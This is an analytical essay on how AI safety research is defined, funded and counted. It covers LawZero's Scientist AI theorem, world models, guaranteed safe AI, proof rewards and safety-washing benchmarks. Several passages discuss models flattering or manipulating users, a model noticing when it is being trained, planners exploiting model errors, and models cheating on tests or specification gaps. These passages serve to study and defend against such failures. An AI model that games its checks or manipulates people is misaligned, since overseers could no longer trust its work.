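Bibliometric counts, such as the Emerging Technology Observatory's, cover far more papers than a small team can read, so they use software to decide which ones concern AI safety. The software can identify a relevant paper that never uses the phrase "AI safety", but it has to work from the text it is given. If that text is a title and an abstract about types and queues, it won't show that a safety programme paid for the research. The result also depends on the examples the software's designers used. If they thought of AI safety mainly as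 making neural networks reliable, the software would probably count a paper on a neural car controller and miss one on a language for writing specifications.

Searching acknowledgements for the names of funders would find the queue paper. This search applies the institution test, so it has the weaknesses that ARIA's changes of heading revealed, and it would bring in projects with only a weak theory of change. It would still be useful as a second search because its errors are different. Papers that appear in both searches can safely be included, and a person should read those that appear only in the acknowledgements search.

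### The Singapore list

The Singapore Consensus is the clearest source on whether verification belongs to AI safety, though it contains no numbers. Researchers from several countries wrote the first edition in 2025, dividing safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The second edition followed in July 2026.

In the 2026 edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute divides developing trustworthy systems into three stages. Specification defines the system's purpose, design and implementation cover how to build it, and verification assesses "if the system works as specified". Careful engineering ordinarily follows this sequence, and two of the three stages correspond to parts of guaranteed safe AI. A formal-methods researcher can cite this division as evidence that formal methods have a recognised place in AI safety.

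The list of priorities is weaker evidence about any particular project. Its use of "verification" is broad enough to include testing, so the heading doesn't single out proofs. Design and implementation take up about seven pages and specification about one, which suggests that the contributors had more to say about design and implementation, but page counts are a poor measure of importance. The list also describes research that people ought to do, so it would look the same whether 10 people or 10,000 were working on verification.

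A surveyor who counted every paper on a topic from the Singapore list would include a great deal of computer science by people who never connected their work with AI. For example, constraint programming with proof certificates is clearly verification, but its most obvious use is still planning timetables and delivery routes.

### What would the next count include?

The 2025 review covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. ARIA announced its turn toward cybersecurity on 28 November 2025, two days before that period ended, so the review describes the programme almost exactly as it was before the change.

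The next edition would have to deal with that change. "We don't cover security or resilience at all," Arb Research states, and its exclusions include automated cybersecurity. If the reviewers kept these rules, they would leave out most of ARIA's £22 million of cybersecurity projects. They might still count the work on containing AI agents under "control", the agenda that tries to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be hostile. The theory projects would still be eligible, but the search is likely to miss their papers.

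The entry for guaranteed safe AI could therefore be smaller in a year when ARIA committed more money than before. Much of that change would come from a rule about security, but someone comparing the two editions might conclude that researchers had lost interest in the idea.

The reviewers may not apply the rule so strictly. Two of the five outputs they listed in 2025 concern verified software, which ARIA's cybersecurity teams are also producing. A proof that a firewall's code is correct could count as guaranteed safe AI if its authors presented it as a test of AI-written proofs, but not if they presented it as a defence against hackers. To be consistent, the reviewers would have to decide whether a proof's purpose or the method of finding it matters more. Their definition gives more weight to purpose, but the 2025 list suggests that in practice they also consider the method.

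No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the series may still continue, since the 2025 edition came out in mid-December. The reviewers expect the field to grow too large for people to list by hand, and one of them wrote in the comments that they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year. A change like ARIA's could then appear in the review soon after it happened, but it would be harder to compare years unless the reviewers also kept dated copies.

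## How do AI laboratories label their own world-model and proof research?

Surveyors can't interview every researcher, so they rely partly on how organisations describe themselves, and these descriptions differ more than the research does. Zou groups Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as leaders of the renewed interest in world models. But Bengio's LawZero calls its work AI safety, while AMI Labs, which LeCun chairs, lists safety as one of four features of its systems. Google DeepMind presents its Genie world models mainly as simulators and as a step towards general AI. None of the three descriptions includes a rule for deciding what counts as safety research.

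### LawZero: a predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero calls itself "a global AI safety nonprofit startup". When it opened in June 2025, with more than 15 researchers, it presented Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents that leading companies were building. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how the system would work:

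1. Software rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. If a builder writes that a bridge is safe, the data record only that the builder wrote this. Measurements, completed computations and proven statements can go in as facts.
2. A neural network learns to estimate the probability of any statement, including whether the bridge really is safe. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might account for the evidence, for example that the builder wants to be paid.
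3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the network how much the answer would raise the risk of a harm that people have specified. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

This falls somewhere between a learned world model and an explicit one, because people can't interpret the network's weights but can read and dispute its hypotheses, which are written as sentences.

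LawZero's main safety claim is that its training method would give its predictor no incentive to manipulate people. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them, because flattery wins approval. LawZero would instead train its predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance.

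They illustrate it with a point that moves left or right along a line, where published forecasts influence the moves. A predictor that has to treat left and right as mirror images can't steer the point to +5 from every starting position, because it would have to push right from zero, where the symmetry allows no push either way. It could still steer the point to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries the world has. The example also assumes that the predictor fully respects the symmetry. LawZero requires this only of the training process, and Bengio and colleagues admit that even this is hard to test from the system's behaviour.

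### What does LawZero's theorem prove?

Training involves chance, so the same method can produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well each one fits the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Within each band the share after training is then at most *C* × *R*, so overall

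P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The result depends almost entirely on the size of the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In an invented example, a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger in 30 separate answers, and an untrained predictor has an even chance of doing so in each. If those chances are independent, *R* is 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. If training multiplies *R* by no more than 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most about one in a million.

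The weak point is the assumption of independence. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so a single unfounded belief about a toxic chemical could spoil all 30. If that happened in one untrained predictor in 1,000, the same *C* of 1,000 would give an upper limit of 1, which rules nothing out. The argument for a small *C*, that nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors, is plausible, but training could still favour them by accident. Nobody has yet measured either number on a trained Scientist AI.

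The evidence so far is therefore mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the software in the first step must achieve but don't supply a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test the assumptions. LawZero has also published experiments, but on existing language models. In one study, its researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the models could detect the disturbance and often say which sentence it had affected. The finding matters for safety because a model that notices such disturbances might work out when someone is training it, but the finding doesn't show that Scientist AI would be honest.

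The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors, and it takes the definition of harm as given. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They reply that an imperfect definition is enough, because only the guardrail uses it and training never optimises against it. That is a better answer than Gleave had when he worried that this research agenda pushed the hard parts into the specification, but the guardrail will still let through any harm that the definition misses.

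LawZero writes on its homepage that Scientist AI works without hidden goals or preferences, "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment". The paper supports only the weaker claim that one source of misalignment is unlikely under certain assumptions.

### Safety money or money for national capacity?

LawZero's backers have mostly accepted the safety label, though often alongside another one. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero began with US$30 million from donors. In August 2025, the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop Scientist AI, which LawZero said would help create safety guardrails and also be useful in drug discovery. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale.

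The largest sum came in September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, probably more than twice the budget of ARIA's whole programme. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that the next generation of AI was safe. The two governments had already linked these aims in February. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), which is mainly about reducing dependence on foreign technology, mentions LawZero as a possible partner.

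Someone surveying safety spending could reasonably count the researchers' salaries. The data centres are harder to classify, because a government that wanted domestic computing power might have paid for some of them anyway. The funding is also described as "up to" C$300 million, which is a reason to wait before adding the full amount to any total.

LawZero's plans make it even harder to separate safety from capability. It expects Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions, but also to serve as a "research acceleration tool" in medicine, climate science and cybersecurity. It says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, and that it is now working on agentic extensions. If LawZero is right, every improvement in the predictor makes it both safer and more useful. But other people could put the same predictor inside an agent, and Bengio and colleagues say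 their guarantees don't prevent this.

Arb Research's 2025 survey puts Scientist AI under "Safety by construction", next to guaranteed safe AI, and names LawZero as a participant in guaranteed safe AI. This classification looks right on the merits, but Arb Research is no longer a fully independent judge, because LawZero's 2026 paper lists it as an affiliation for four of the 16 authors. The paper came out about seven months after the survey, so it doesn't show that the connection influenced the 2025 entry, but readers of the next edition should know about it.

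### AMI Labs: planning within guardrails

LeCun has argued that an AI system would be controllable if it planned its actions with a world model, under objectives that its designers had built in. In a chemical plant, for instance, such a system might use its world model to predict the temperature under many sequences of valve settings, reject any sequence that broke the temperature limit, and choose the cheapest of the rest. An engineer could lower the limit by changing one number, without retraining the model, whereas a rule that a chatbot has learned from millions of examples is much harder to change.

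AMI Labs now gives a shorter version of this argument. It says it is building systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and "are controllable and safe". Its main goal is understanding the real world. Its world models would let agents predict the results of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails", and it lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare among the uses where safety matters. This description does not cover how the guardrails work, and it includes no test results or bound on the probability of failure.

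The design has two of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI, a world model and guardrails that serve as a specification, but it has no verifier. This is a serious gap because a planner tends to exploit its model's mistakes. Suppose the chemical plant's planner compares 1,000 sequences, of which 100 would overheat the plant, and the world model misses 2% of those 100. Two dangerous sequences then remain among the 902 that look acceptable. A random choice would land on one of them about once in 450 times, but the planner picks the cheapest sequence, so if running too hot saves money, it may pick a dangerous one nearly every time.

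AMI's models learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore details they can't predict, like the exact movement of leaves in the wind. This saves effort and is probably a good way to build a predictor. But accidents often begin with something unpredictable, such as a child running into the road, so someone has to test whether the model drops only harmless details. Zou's objection that most world models leave out the limits of safe operation also applies here, though Zou still expects such models to be an essential foundation for later systems.

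Outsiders have said little for or against AMI's safety claim. *AMI Labs*, a listing by the investor Serena, puts the company under "AI & Data" and mentions "an emphasis on safety and reliability". Arb Research's 2025 survey lists LeCun's earlier work at Meta only among inactive agendas. AMI's account of itself fits a company that wants to sell reliable machines. For its research to count as AI safety in the sense that surveys use, someone would have to show that the guardrails hold when a capable planner searches for ways around them.

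### Genie: worlds for training agents

Google DeepMind makes the weakest claim to the safety label. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduces a model that turns a written prompt into a world that a user can move around in at 24 frames per second, and that stays consistent for a few minutes. It calls world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, because developers could use them to train agents in an unlimited variety of surroundings. *Project Genie*, Google's announcement of a version for paying subscribers in the United States, again links world models to building AGI.

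In the 2025 announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter discuss safety mainly in terms of Genie's own risks. They say that a model that responds in real time and can generate almost any scene creates new problems. Google DeepMind therefore gave access first to a small group of academics and creators. Limiting early access is responsible product development, and a company could do the same for a video game.

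They do mention one use that could become safety research. Genie could "make it possible to evaluate agents' performance, and explore their weaknesses". Users can also change a world while an agent is in it, by altering the weather or adding an object, to see how the agent handles surprises. Both features could be used in the kind of testing that Rosas and colleagues want to make cheaper.

The evidence, however, supports using Genie to train agents. Google DeepMind put SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, into worlds that Genie had generated and gave it goals to reach. This showed that the two systems work together and that an agent can carry out fairly long sequences of actions there, but not that an agent that behaves well in Genie will behave well elsewhere. Genie also has limits that matter for safety tests in particular. It has trouble simulating several independent agents,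 can't reproduce real places accurately, and runs for only minutes at a time. A tester could use it to check whether a robot trips over a box, but can't yet use it to check how a robot behaves among people over a week.

Arb Research's definition requires an intention to prevent harm from future AI, so it would exclude Genie. A separate project that used Genie to look for dangerous behaviour in agents could qualify.

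Genie shares one property with Scientist AI. In the SIMA tests, Genie had no information about the agent's goal and simulated what followed from each action. More generally, a video model that learns only to match recorded footage isn't rewarded for how its predictions affect the world, which is roughly what LawZero requires of its predictor. That can't be enough to make something a safety project, because ordinary video prediction would then qualify. LawZero adds a way to ask about specific harms and a guardrail that acts on the answer.

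### When is a proof a safety measure?

Automated proof raises the same question. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by AI. About 45% (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to "...and the proof is checked in Lean", a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes proof assistants among mathematicians. Guaranteed safe AI also depends on checkable proofs, but those proofs have to be about what a system will do. A proof of a theorem about prime numbers does not show how the model that produced it would behave if it controlled a power grid.

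Anthropic's work on open-source libraries, which also used AI to find proofs, is much closer to assurance because the proofs concern software that people run. What people still have to take on trust depends on what has been proved:

| Type of proof | What it establishes | What people still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked mathematical theorem | The statement follows from the axioms | That the formal statement means what mathematicians intended |
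| Verified software library | The code has the stated security properties | That these are the properties that matter |
| Gatekeeper's certificate | The risk stays within a limit, according to a world model | The world model and the specification |
| LawZero's theorem | A dangerous predictor is unlikely if *C* × *R* is small | That both numbers are small enough |

In every case the people also have to trust whatever checked the proof, whether a program or a human reader.

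A missing certificate also matters less in mathematics than in assurance. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without checkable code. Mathematicians can still read these manuscripts, find mistakes and learn from them, but a gatekeeper would have to reject them all. A high success rate at proving theorems is therefore impressive as mathematics but isn't enough for a safety system, which also needs a good plan for when no proof is available.

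Work on proofs can still move from one category to the other when a later use connects it to safety. LawZero's predictor would accept proven statements as facts, so a library of checked theorems could become training data for a safety project. Companies could also use proof checkers in training, as Dalrymple hoped, and this would also make the models better at mathematics.

OpenAI published the manuscripts as mathematics, which was accurate. It is less clear how OpenAI would classify a project on proving things about its own models. Arb Research's 2025 survey names several OpenAI safety teams but lists "None" under "Public alignment agenda", so outsiders have no list of problems to check a new project against.

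Without a published rule for what counts as safety research, an outsider can still check whether concern about a danger changed the design. LawZero avoids training on real-world outcomes, a method other companies rely on to build agents, because it thinks the method is dangerous. This choice is stronger evidence of a safety purpose than anything on its homepage. AMI's guardrails might pass the same check if the company explained how they constrain the planner. The visible effect of safety concerns on Genie was to limit who could use the model first.

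## Is the safety label misleading?

Critics often accuse a company or research group of safety-washing when they think it has stretched the word "safety". They may mean that the group is dishonest, that its work is sincere but likely to fail, or that its work is useful but mostly makes AI more capable, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Where the word came from

The word "safetywashing" imitates "greenwashing", the practice of making misleading claims about helping the environment. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word for presenting a project as better for AI alignment than it is. Scholl's example was a company that planned to train a model to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter remembered hearing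 it often in 2018 from people who worked on AI ethics, though Scholl had searched for it before posting and found little.

The meaning of "safety-washing" soon widened to include cases where nobody was lying. Another commenter had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, had only a strained account of how this would make AI safer, and worried that many people in the field were making the same mistake. *Beware safety-washing*, a post from January 2023, kept to the narrower sense of misleading people about how safe a product is or how much a company cares about safety. A reader replied that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word could become a "bludgeon" against people who prefer a different approach.

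### Has anyone accused these researchers of dishonesty?

Accusations that name specific world-model or formal-methods researchers are hard to find. Nora Ammann, who later became director of Safeguarded AI, considered the most substantive critiques of guaranteed safe AI to be Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal verification and maintains a widely used software testing tool. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both argue that supporters promise too much, but neither calls them insincere.

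There are still reasons to expect some exaggeration. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with Scholl's post, describes three ways capabilities work comes to be called safety research. People assume that anything by a well-known safety researcher is about safety, companies want good publicity, and researchers adapt their grant applications to what funders want to hear.

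In formal methods, someone other than the researcher often applies the safety label. The queue paper from ARIA's modal types project isn't presented as AI safety work, so it misleads nobody, but a survey that counted it because of its funder might. LawZero comes closer to misleading readers, because it promises on its homepage to eliminate the risks of misalignment, which goes well beyond its own theorem. But it also published the theorem with its assumptions, so the promise looks more like overenthusiastic publicity than pretence. Grant applications would be the best place to look for claims tailored to funders, but outsiders can seldom read them.

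### How Ren and colleagues measured the problem

In the comments on Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks recommended a questionnaire in which researchers would explain how their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. Another commenter expected people to rush through it just before the deadline, like a student ethics form, because almost any AI paper can be connected with safety if the argument is loose enough. Two years later Hendrycks co-authored the Ren study, which relied on measurement instead of explanations.

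Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything except general ability. They started with 12 ordinary capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. For each model *i* and test *j*, let *z*(*i*, *j*) be the number of standard deviations by which the model beats the average. The model's capability score is a weighted sum,

score(*i*) = *w*(1)*z*(*i*, 1) + … + *w*(12)*z*(*i*, 12),

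with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible, subject to their squares adding up to 1. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) If all the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score √12, or about 3.5. Among 26 chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, the correlation is

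*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues found about the same correlation with capability for several well-known safety benchmarks. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

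| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers hard science questions used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench with human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
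| Doesn't repeat users' opinions back to them | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. So a company could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues conclude only that truthfulness will probably improve without special effort, which is what the counterfactual test checks. They don't conclude that truthfulness is unimportant, and their correlations don't rule out a technique that makes a particular model more truthful without making it more capable.

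The result most relevant to probabilistic world models concerns calibration, or whether events that a model gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Suppose one model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers and is right 90% of the time, while another assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they get different Brier scores. This common measure averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. Among language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and Brier score performance, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration. If LawZero reported only Brier scores for Scientist AI, readers could mistake any gain in knowledge for a gain in calibration.

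### Later checks on the method

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. They followed up on the earlier study but didn't directly replicate it, because they used different benchmarks and a simpler capability measure. Their results mostly support the warning that safety scores can track capability, but also show how much this finding depends on which score is used.

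One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell which records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models' F1 scores, the headline measure, had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the share of harmless records they correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Depending on which score they cite, someone could use R-Judge to argue that safety is mostly capability or that the two have little to do with each other.

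A worse problem is that a program can outscore some models on F1, the headline score, by answering "unsafe" every time. If a fraction *π* of the records is unsafe, that program gets an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

A small sample also misled Wang and colleagues. Across seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between clearing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is more reliable, but a developer that tests only its last few models could find almost any correlation.

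*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the more basic problem that harm depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model. The knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help a poisoner. Even when a correlation shows that a benchmark adds little to existing capability tests, it can't show how dangerous a model will be in use.

### Can the method be applied to proofs and world models?

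The method can't yet answer the question for proofs or world models because the necessary benchmarks don't exist. Ren and colleagues left out safety areas that had no well-established benchmarks, and none of their tests involves a proof tool or an explicit world model. A language for writing specifications has no score that varies from one AI model to another.

Benchmarks for proving software correct now exist. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a language model can write a program and prove it correct from a specification alone in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing machine-checked proofs. These scores measure the prover's skill and would almost certainly rise with general ability. They may be less closely linked to ability in pure mathematics. Lummis (2026) writes in *GSAI Seminar March 2026* that the methods behind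 the most impressive AI proofs of theorems don't carry over directly to software.

Such a correlation would not show that the whole field is safety-washing. A gatekeeper is supposed to be safe because its checker rejects bad proofs, however clever the AI that wrote them. A better test would give the same gatekeeper plans from weaker and stronger AI systems and count the dangerous plans it lets through. If that number stayed low as the systems became stronger, the protection would be separate from capability. The testers would also have to count the safe plans it rejected, because a gatekeeper that blocks everything has the same defect as the program that always answers "unsafe".

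The Ren study argues that long chains of verbal reasoning from a distant danger back to a research project are a poor guide to what will help. This criticism applies to formal methods even without a benchmark, and ARIA's case for funding type theory is such a chain. That is a good reason to want an early demonstration, though it doesn't show that the chain is wrong.

### Can guaranteed safe AI deliver what it promises?

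Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) made the strongest claim, that building AI to satisfy proven requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". The guaranteed safe AI proposal of 2024 was broader. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is more modest still, arguing that the approach deserves serious investment but may fail and would not remove every risk. Some of Dickson's objections therefore weaken the 2023 claim more than they weaken Ammann's.

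Dickson begins with the fact that proofs are about symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers proved that part of its onboard computer system had no design errors, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

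Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model has to be sound but not exact. For example, the claim that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful even though it doesn't predict the temperature. A monitor and a backup controller would deal with surprises, as with the water tank. Every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and in this one they are written down where people can inspect them.

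This is a good reply as long as the bound is tight enough. A true bound of "below 50 degrees" proves that the machine is safe if it fails at 60, but not if it fails at 45, and then the gatekeeper has to refuse a plan that may be safe. A critic of Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound bounds are feasible. The critic also says that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That seems wrong, because when a guarantee is conditional, it is useful to know if the condition has failed.

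The next premise is that the systems that matter most are too complicated to model. Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to make provably safe. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person might require detailed measurements of the person's body and a simulation of all of it. As of 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

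Ammann replies that showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating the body. Researchers could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. Ammann accepts that this would block some useful gene therapies. A commenter who says he co-wrote the 2023 paper suggests a simpler approach, in which a board of experts would approve a list of safe sequences and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else.

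The approved list is the better answer, because it requires a guarantee about a machine rather than about biology. But it guarantees much less, since it depends on the board having judged each sequence correctly and doesn't cover other ways of making DNA. Ammann's protein check is more ambitious but too narrow for the whole machine, since someone could order the gene for a toxin, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

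Ammann also mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulator that modeled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulator was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but it gives less support to the hope of guaranteed models, because the simulator had no proven limit on its errors.

The remaining gap is the specification, because people may be unable to write down what they mean by "safe", especially for situations nobody has foreseen. Ammann proposes specifying less. Engineers can list the states a power grid must never enter without defining human values, and AI assistants can look for surprising cases the list misses. In some designs, engineers only have to prove that a backup controller could still rescue the system over the next couple of steps. Ammann accepts that this won't work for chatbots,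 because natural language is too open-ended.

That concession supports a complaint by the same critic of Ammann's post, that advocates describe closed, well-understood systems when they discuss feasibility, but say that powerful AI in general needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for the work's importance. This seems to be the most serious objection, because Ammann's examples are plausible but narrow, and the dangers that motivate the research are much broader. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide wide protection, particularly if they secure critical infrastructure, but they would still leave out AI systems that deal mainly with people.

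Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can prove anything useful about the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Ammann largely agrees, but the proofs in guaranteed safe AI concern what the network proposes to do, not the numbers inside it. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with the harder work of writing models and specifications. Dickson was right about proofs. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that success rates on automatic verification benchmarks rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But these benchmarks supply the specification in advance, so the improvement doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt about writing models and specifications.

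Hatfield-Dodds has offered to bet on the outcome. He and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal settled most of the terms in the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post on the projects that supporters would like to see. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has made at least three copies of a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. If someone does, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. A lock is far simpler than a biology laboratory, so failure to make one would be some evidence against the more ambitious projects, though it might only mean that nobody found the lock worth paying for.

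### Is software security AI safety?

Ammann thinks securing software would be a large achievement in itself. AI tools that look for bugs help attackers as much as defenders, whereas software with no exploitable bugs could let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". A commenter replied that better software security would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda", and later granted that it could be part of one.

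Another commenter argued for counting computer security as AI safety work because it is "inescapably connected to AI safety". Suppose a company builds a powerful AI system that does what its developers intend, and hopes to use it to slow a dangerous race. If a hostile government steals a copy, it can use that copy to defeat the plan, and the commenter argued that the leading companies' security isn't good enough to prevent this. Others in the discussion pointed out that secure software would also help people confine an AI system they don't trust.

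These arguments are convincing for software that protects an AI model from theft or keeps an AI agent inside its limits, but not for all verified software. For example, Tegmark says his team is building the first formally verified messaging app, based on Signal. Like a verified firewall, it would stop human hackers as well as AI systems, so the term "security research" describes it fully. A funder could still support the app from a safety budget if AI-driven attacks were the danger the funder most wanted to reduce.

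### Do rewards for proofs make AI safer or just stronger?

The charge that safety work mostly advances capabilities is strongest against training models with proof checkers, which ARIA hoped leading companies would do with its toolkit. The model writes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted proofs more likely.

Rewarding a model for proofs rather than passed tests makes cheating harder. Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests are (3, 5) and (2, 9). A program that always returns the second number passes both tests. But if the specification requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them, no valid proof can show that this program meets it. If the person writing the specification forgets the second condition, however, the model can meet the specification by adding the inputs'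 absolute values. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless. Proof rewards therefore stop a model from exploiting gaps in the tests, but it can still exploit gaps in the specification.

Proof rewards also seem to make models better at mathematics. Ammann notes that as researchers trained language models with feedback from proof assistants, success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. The models probably differed in other ways too, so the training method can't be assumed to explain the whole gain. The figure also doesn't show whether these models reason better outside mathematics, or cheat less when no checker is verifying their work. The safety case for proof rewards depends heavily on whether they reduce cheating in that situation. Researchers could test this fairly simply by training two copies of a model, one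 with proof rewards and one with ordinary tests, and comparing how often they cheat on tasks that neither has seen.

Until someone runs such a comparison, the evidence is better for the gain in capability than for any lasting gain in honesty. But when a company uses the checker to decide what an AI system may do, a stronger prover gets more safe plans approved, and the checker still blocks plans without a valid proof.

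### Which charges fit which projects?

The table gives a judgement for each kind of work. Under "Promises too much", it shows whether the usual safety claim goes beyond the evidence.

| Kind of work | Insincere label | Promises too much | Mainly advances capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type theory and specification languages | No evidence | Rarely, since the papers claim little | Probably not |
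| Gatekeepers for well-understood machines | No evidence | Not if the claim is relative to a model | Unclear |
| Guarantees for AI that deals with people or open environments | No evidence | Yes | Unclear |
| Verified software | No evidence | Only as a defence against misaligned AI in general | No, mainly security |
| Proof rewards for general-purpose models | No evidence | Probably, if sold as a way to make models honest | Probably |
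| Learned video models | No evidence | Depends on the developer's claim | Yes |

"No evidence" appears in the second column both because little public information is available and because few people have made accusations. Comparing a few published grant proposals with the same researchers' papers would test their sincerity much better than anything the critics have offered.

Researchers can often avoid the charge of promising too much by wording their claims more carefully. Engineers can check a claim such as "This controller keeps the grid within these limits if the model is right." The name "guaranteed safe AI" is harder to defend. One researcher who works on the approach wrote that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if the approach is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

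Rewording the safety label does not answer the objection that some of this work advances capabilities. A company that trains its main model on proofs gets a stronger reasoner and would probably have done the training anyway. Calling that training safety work is likely to mislead unless the company also shows that the model behaves better on tasks where nothing checks its answers.

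## What does the label do to grant portfolios and careers?

Even when the safety label misleads nobody, it affects which projects get money and who works on them. Most simply, only projects that count as safety research can apply to safety funders such as the UK AI Security Institute.

The label also gives access to budgets earmarked for AI safety, because foundations need safety projects to spend that money on. Schmidt Sciences' page *Evan Miyazono* lists a grant to Atlas Computing, a small nonprofit, for a tool that helps people write and check formal specifications of computer code. The money came from a programme called "AI Safety Science". A later copy of the page lists the same grant, with the same description, under "Science of Trustworthy AI", so anyone who adds up safety grants by searching programme names for "safety" will now miss it.

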